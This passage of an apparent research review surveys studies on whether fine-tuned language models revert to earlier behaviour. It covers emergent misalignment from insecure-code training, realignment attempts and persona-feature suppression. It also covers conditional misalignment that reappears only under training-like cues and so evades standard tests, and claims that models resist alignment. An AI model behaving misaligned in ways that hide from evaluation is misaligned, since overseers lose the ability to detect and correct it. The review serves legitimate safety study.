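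Two interventions support this account. In the small model, subtracting the average change in the outputs for A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model, removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

OLMo's recall recovered by itself when the new facts were random facts about invented people, but not when they were about the manufacturers of real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. They tested only one pre-trained model and note that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

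Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a return caused by the same process as the departure. It is consistent with the result that gradient flow on a fixed loss never revisits a point, because the network's answers can return while its weights keep moving. It is also a clear example of a return without endorsement, since the training objective gives no weight to A's facts. They come back only because the shift that hid them has started to interfere with the new facts.

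### Reversing emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could also make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse it by fine-tuning a misaligned version of GPT-4o on good examples. That model had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

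Retraining on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced the misaligned share of answers on the 44 test prompts to 0.1 percent. Retraining on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent, although the misalignment had come from training on code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fallen to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So two models can score almost the same on the main test even though one has returned further towards the original policy.

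Researchers can also restore the original behaviour without training. Wang and colleagues found internal features of the model that resemble characters, including a "toxic persona", and reduced misalignment by suppressing them while the model ran. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open-weight models and brought misalignment down to nearly its original rate. This shows that the old behaviour is easy to recover, but the intervention doesn't change the weights, so the model is still misaligned when it stops.

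Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned how robust these reversals are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also the other way round. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. Then they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again after realigning it.

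In a diagram with an arrow for each kind of training, the first result looks like a closed group that contains only aligned behaviour, and the second looks like a closed group in which the model can move in both directions. The lengths of the answers made the difference, so anyone who draws such a diagram from experiments needs to know what else changed along with the advice. When the model did go back and forth, it was following the data researchers gave it at each stage, not reassessing which advice was better.

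### The same test score, different behaviour elsewhere

A model that passes its old test may still behave differently on other inputs. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

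They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the original training data. The model gave misaligned answers about ten times as often. The rate was still only 0.41 percent, or about ten answers out of 2,400, but the original GPT-4o gave none. They found the same pattern with another set of benign examples and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

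The gap was much wider when training mixed the two kinds of data instead of using one after the other. With 90 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions, but 25 percent of the time with the coding instruction. A good result on the standard test can therefore miss a lot of misalignment, though this model had not first become misaligned on that test and then been restored.

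Further training can also reveal differences between methods of preventing misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses attempts to prevent it by restricting the internal directions that training can use. A mild penalty on those directions might have looked successful after one pass through the data, but training bypassed the penalty in a second pass and the misalignment returned. When the restriction removed the directions completely, the misalignment did not return in a second pass.

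These results are a reason to be careful with the word "return". A model that matches its old answers on eight questions may have regained its old policy, or it may have learned a new one that differs from the old only in special circumstances. Even if the model matched its old behavior on every input, that would not show that it endorses that behavior, because its training may have left it no alternative.

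### A pull towards earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models return to earlier behaviour more easily than they move away from it. They argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, the initial training on a very large body of text, because the fine-tuning dataset is much smaller.

The theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing data, because a text that can be predicted well can be stored in less space. Suppose a model fits a large pre-training dataset, a small alignment dataset and a very small third dataset together. As the third dataset grows, the fit to the alignment data changes faster than the fit to the pre-training data, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. If the pre-training set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, that factor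 is about 1,000. The theorem assumes a particular distribution of the data and a model that fits all three datasets at once, whereas actual fine-tuning uses them one after another.

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained later versions on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers written by later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

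The result of 27 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the loss depends partly on how predictable the target answers are. If earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training backwards would have given a lower loss even if the model had no tendency to revert.

The second experiment tests reversion more directly. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as writing positive film reviews, and then on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. A similar pattern appeared when the desired behaviour was safe conversation. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

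Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a sign that the models were close to their pre-training behaviour. That is plausible, but a score for one trait can level off for other reasons, and it can't show that the rest of the policy has returned. The results suggest that some earlier policies are easier to reach than others, but they don't show that a model prefers its earlier policy. A low loss means the model predicts the text well, and it may imitate a policy easily without rating it highly.

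### How far training moves a model

A model that keeps its old skills while it learns new ones has less to recover. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old skills.

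The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and the new model give to answer y, then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

averaged over the questions in the new task. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 percent. So having nearly the same weights is not a reliable sign of having nearly the same skills.

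Shenfeld and colleagues also offer an explanation of why reinforcement learning forgets less. They prove that, under certain conditions, it converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always earn the reward, as measured by the reversed divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀). Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last two are correct. The closest policy that is always correct removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the other two, giving probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 and a divergence of 0.92. Supervised training on examples that always give the third answer would lead to a policy with a divergence of 2.30. In the image experiment, supervised training on examples chosen to keep the divergence small did better than reinforcement learning.

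Later results are mixed:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025), written at about the same time, also finds less forgetting with reinforcement learning. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested two language models. On one dataset, larger divergences went with more forgetting. On another, they often went with less, though each correlation is based on only six data points.
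- *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the old policy on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are similar enough to the old.
- *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which supervised training causes forgetting even though every example is correct, because the model also learns the style of the examples.

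The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems better supported than the claim that a single number predicts forgetting. Both concern what a model keeps, not how easily training could restore what it has lost. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, but this doesn't mean that it chooses its new policy, because an answer becomes more likely when a grader accepts it, whatever the model would say about it.

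### When a network stops learning

Training can return a model to an earlier decision only if the model can still learn. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that networks trained on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence can lose much of their plasticity, the ability to keep learning. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the problem is widespread and proposed randomly reinitializing parts of the network during training.

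Rao and colleagues summarize later research into the causes, which has connected the loss of plasticity with inactive units, growing weights and changes in the curvature of the loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity. However, these networks can represent only linear functions, so they are not a general solution.

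Loss of plasticity makes the third sense of return harder to achieve. A model might recover all its old answers and still learn the next task more slowly than it once would have. Researchers could check this by training the original and restored models on the same new task and comparing how quickly they learn. Rao and colleagues found that the direction in which their adapters moved fluctuated more with each cycle of good and bad advice, which might be a lasting effect of the earlier cycles. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* criticizes evidence based on the similarity of successive adapters because it is only correlational and has no baseline.

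### Asking the revised model

None of these experiments has a revised model evaluate its earlier policy. Wang and colleagues came closest. They used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, to give bad answers. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. These mentions describe the new policy at most, and don't compare it with the old one.

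To test endorsement, researchers would have to measure V_n(m), the value that version n puts on becoming version m, as defined in the discussion of self-modification. If the earlier model is version 0 and the revised model is version 1, the test would compare V_1(0) with V_1(1). Researchers could show version 1 a large sample of unlabeled answers from both versions, in random order, and ask which version should handle future requests. The answer would be more informative if they truthfully told version 1 that they would use the version it chose.

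The experiments above suggest several precautions. The answers should be similar in length and style, or the model may just choose the longer ones. The researchers should ask with and without cues from the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved differently when such cues were present. The researchers should also ask model 0. If both versions choose model 0's answers, the revision may have changed the model's behaviour without changing its standard of evaluation. If each version chooses its own answers, the standard may have changed too, or each may just favour text that resembles its own.

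Experiments would also need to separate changes in values from changes in beliefs. The man who leaves Damascus only changes his mind about where Death is. A trained model might likewise reject its old policy because it now expects users, or a predictor, to respond differently. Researchers could repeat the question and state how users or the predictor will respond. If the model then no longer rejects the old policy, the difference was probably in its beliefs.

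A harder problem is that training also shapes the model's verdict on which version to use. A model that has learned to give bad advice may give bad advice about this too, whether or not it has real preferences. Researchers could check whether its verdicts stay the same across different wordings, and whether they match the choices it makes when it can affect which version runs. Consistent results would be enough to draw the arrows that the path criteria need, though they would not settle whether the model really endorses anything.

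Those arrows might not match the changes that training makes. A few dozen training steps could restore a policy that the revised model rates far below its current one. Similarly, someone could put the man with rewritten utilities back on the road to Damascus although he now prefers Aleppo. A model might also rate its old policy highly when no available training would restore it. Neither the loss nor the number of training steps measures how the revised model's rating of its old policy, V_1(0), compares with its rating of its current one, V_1(1).
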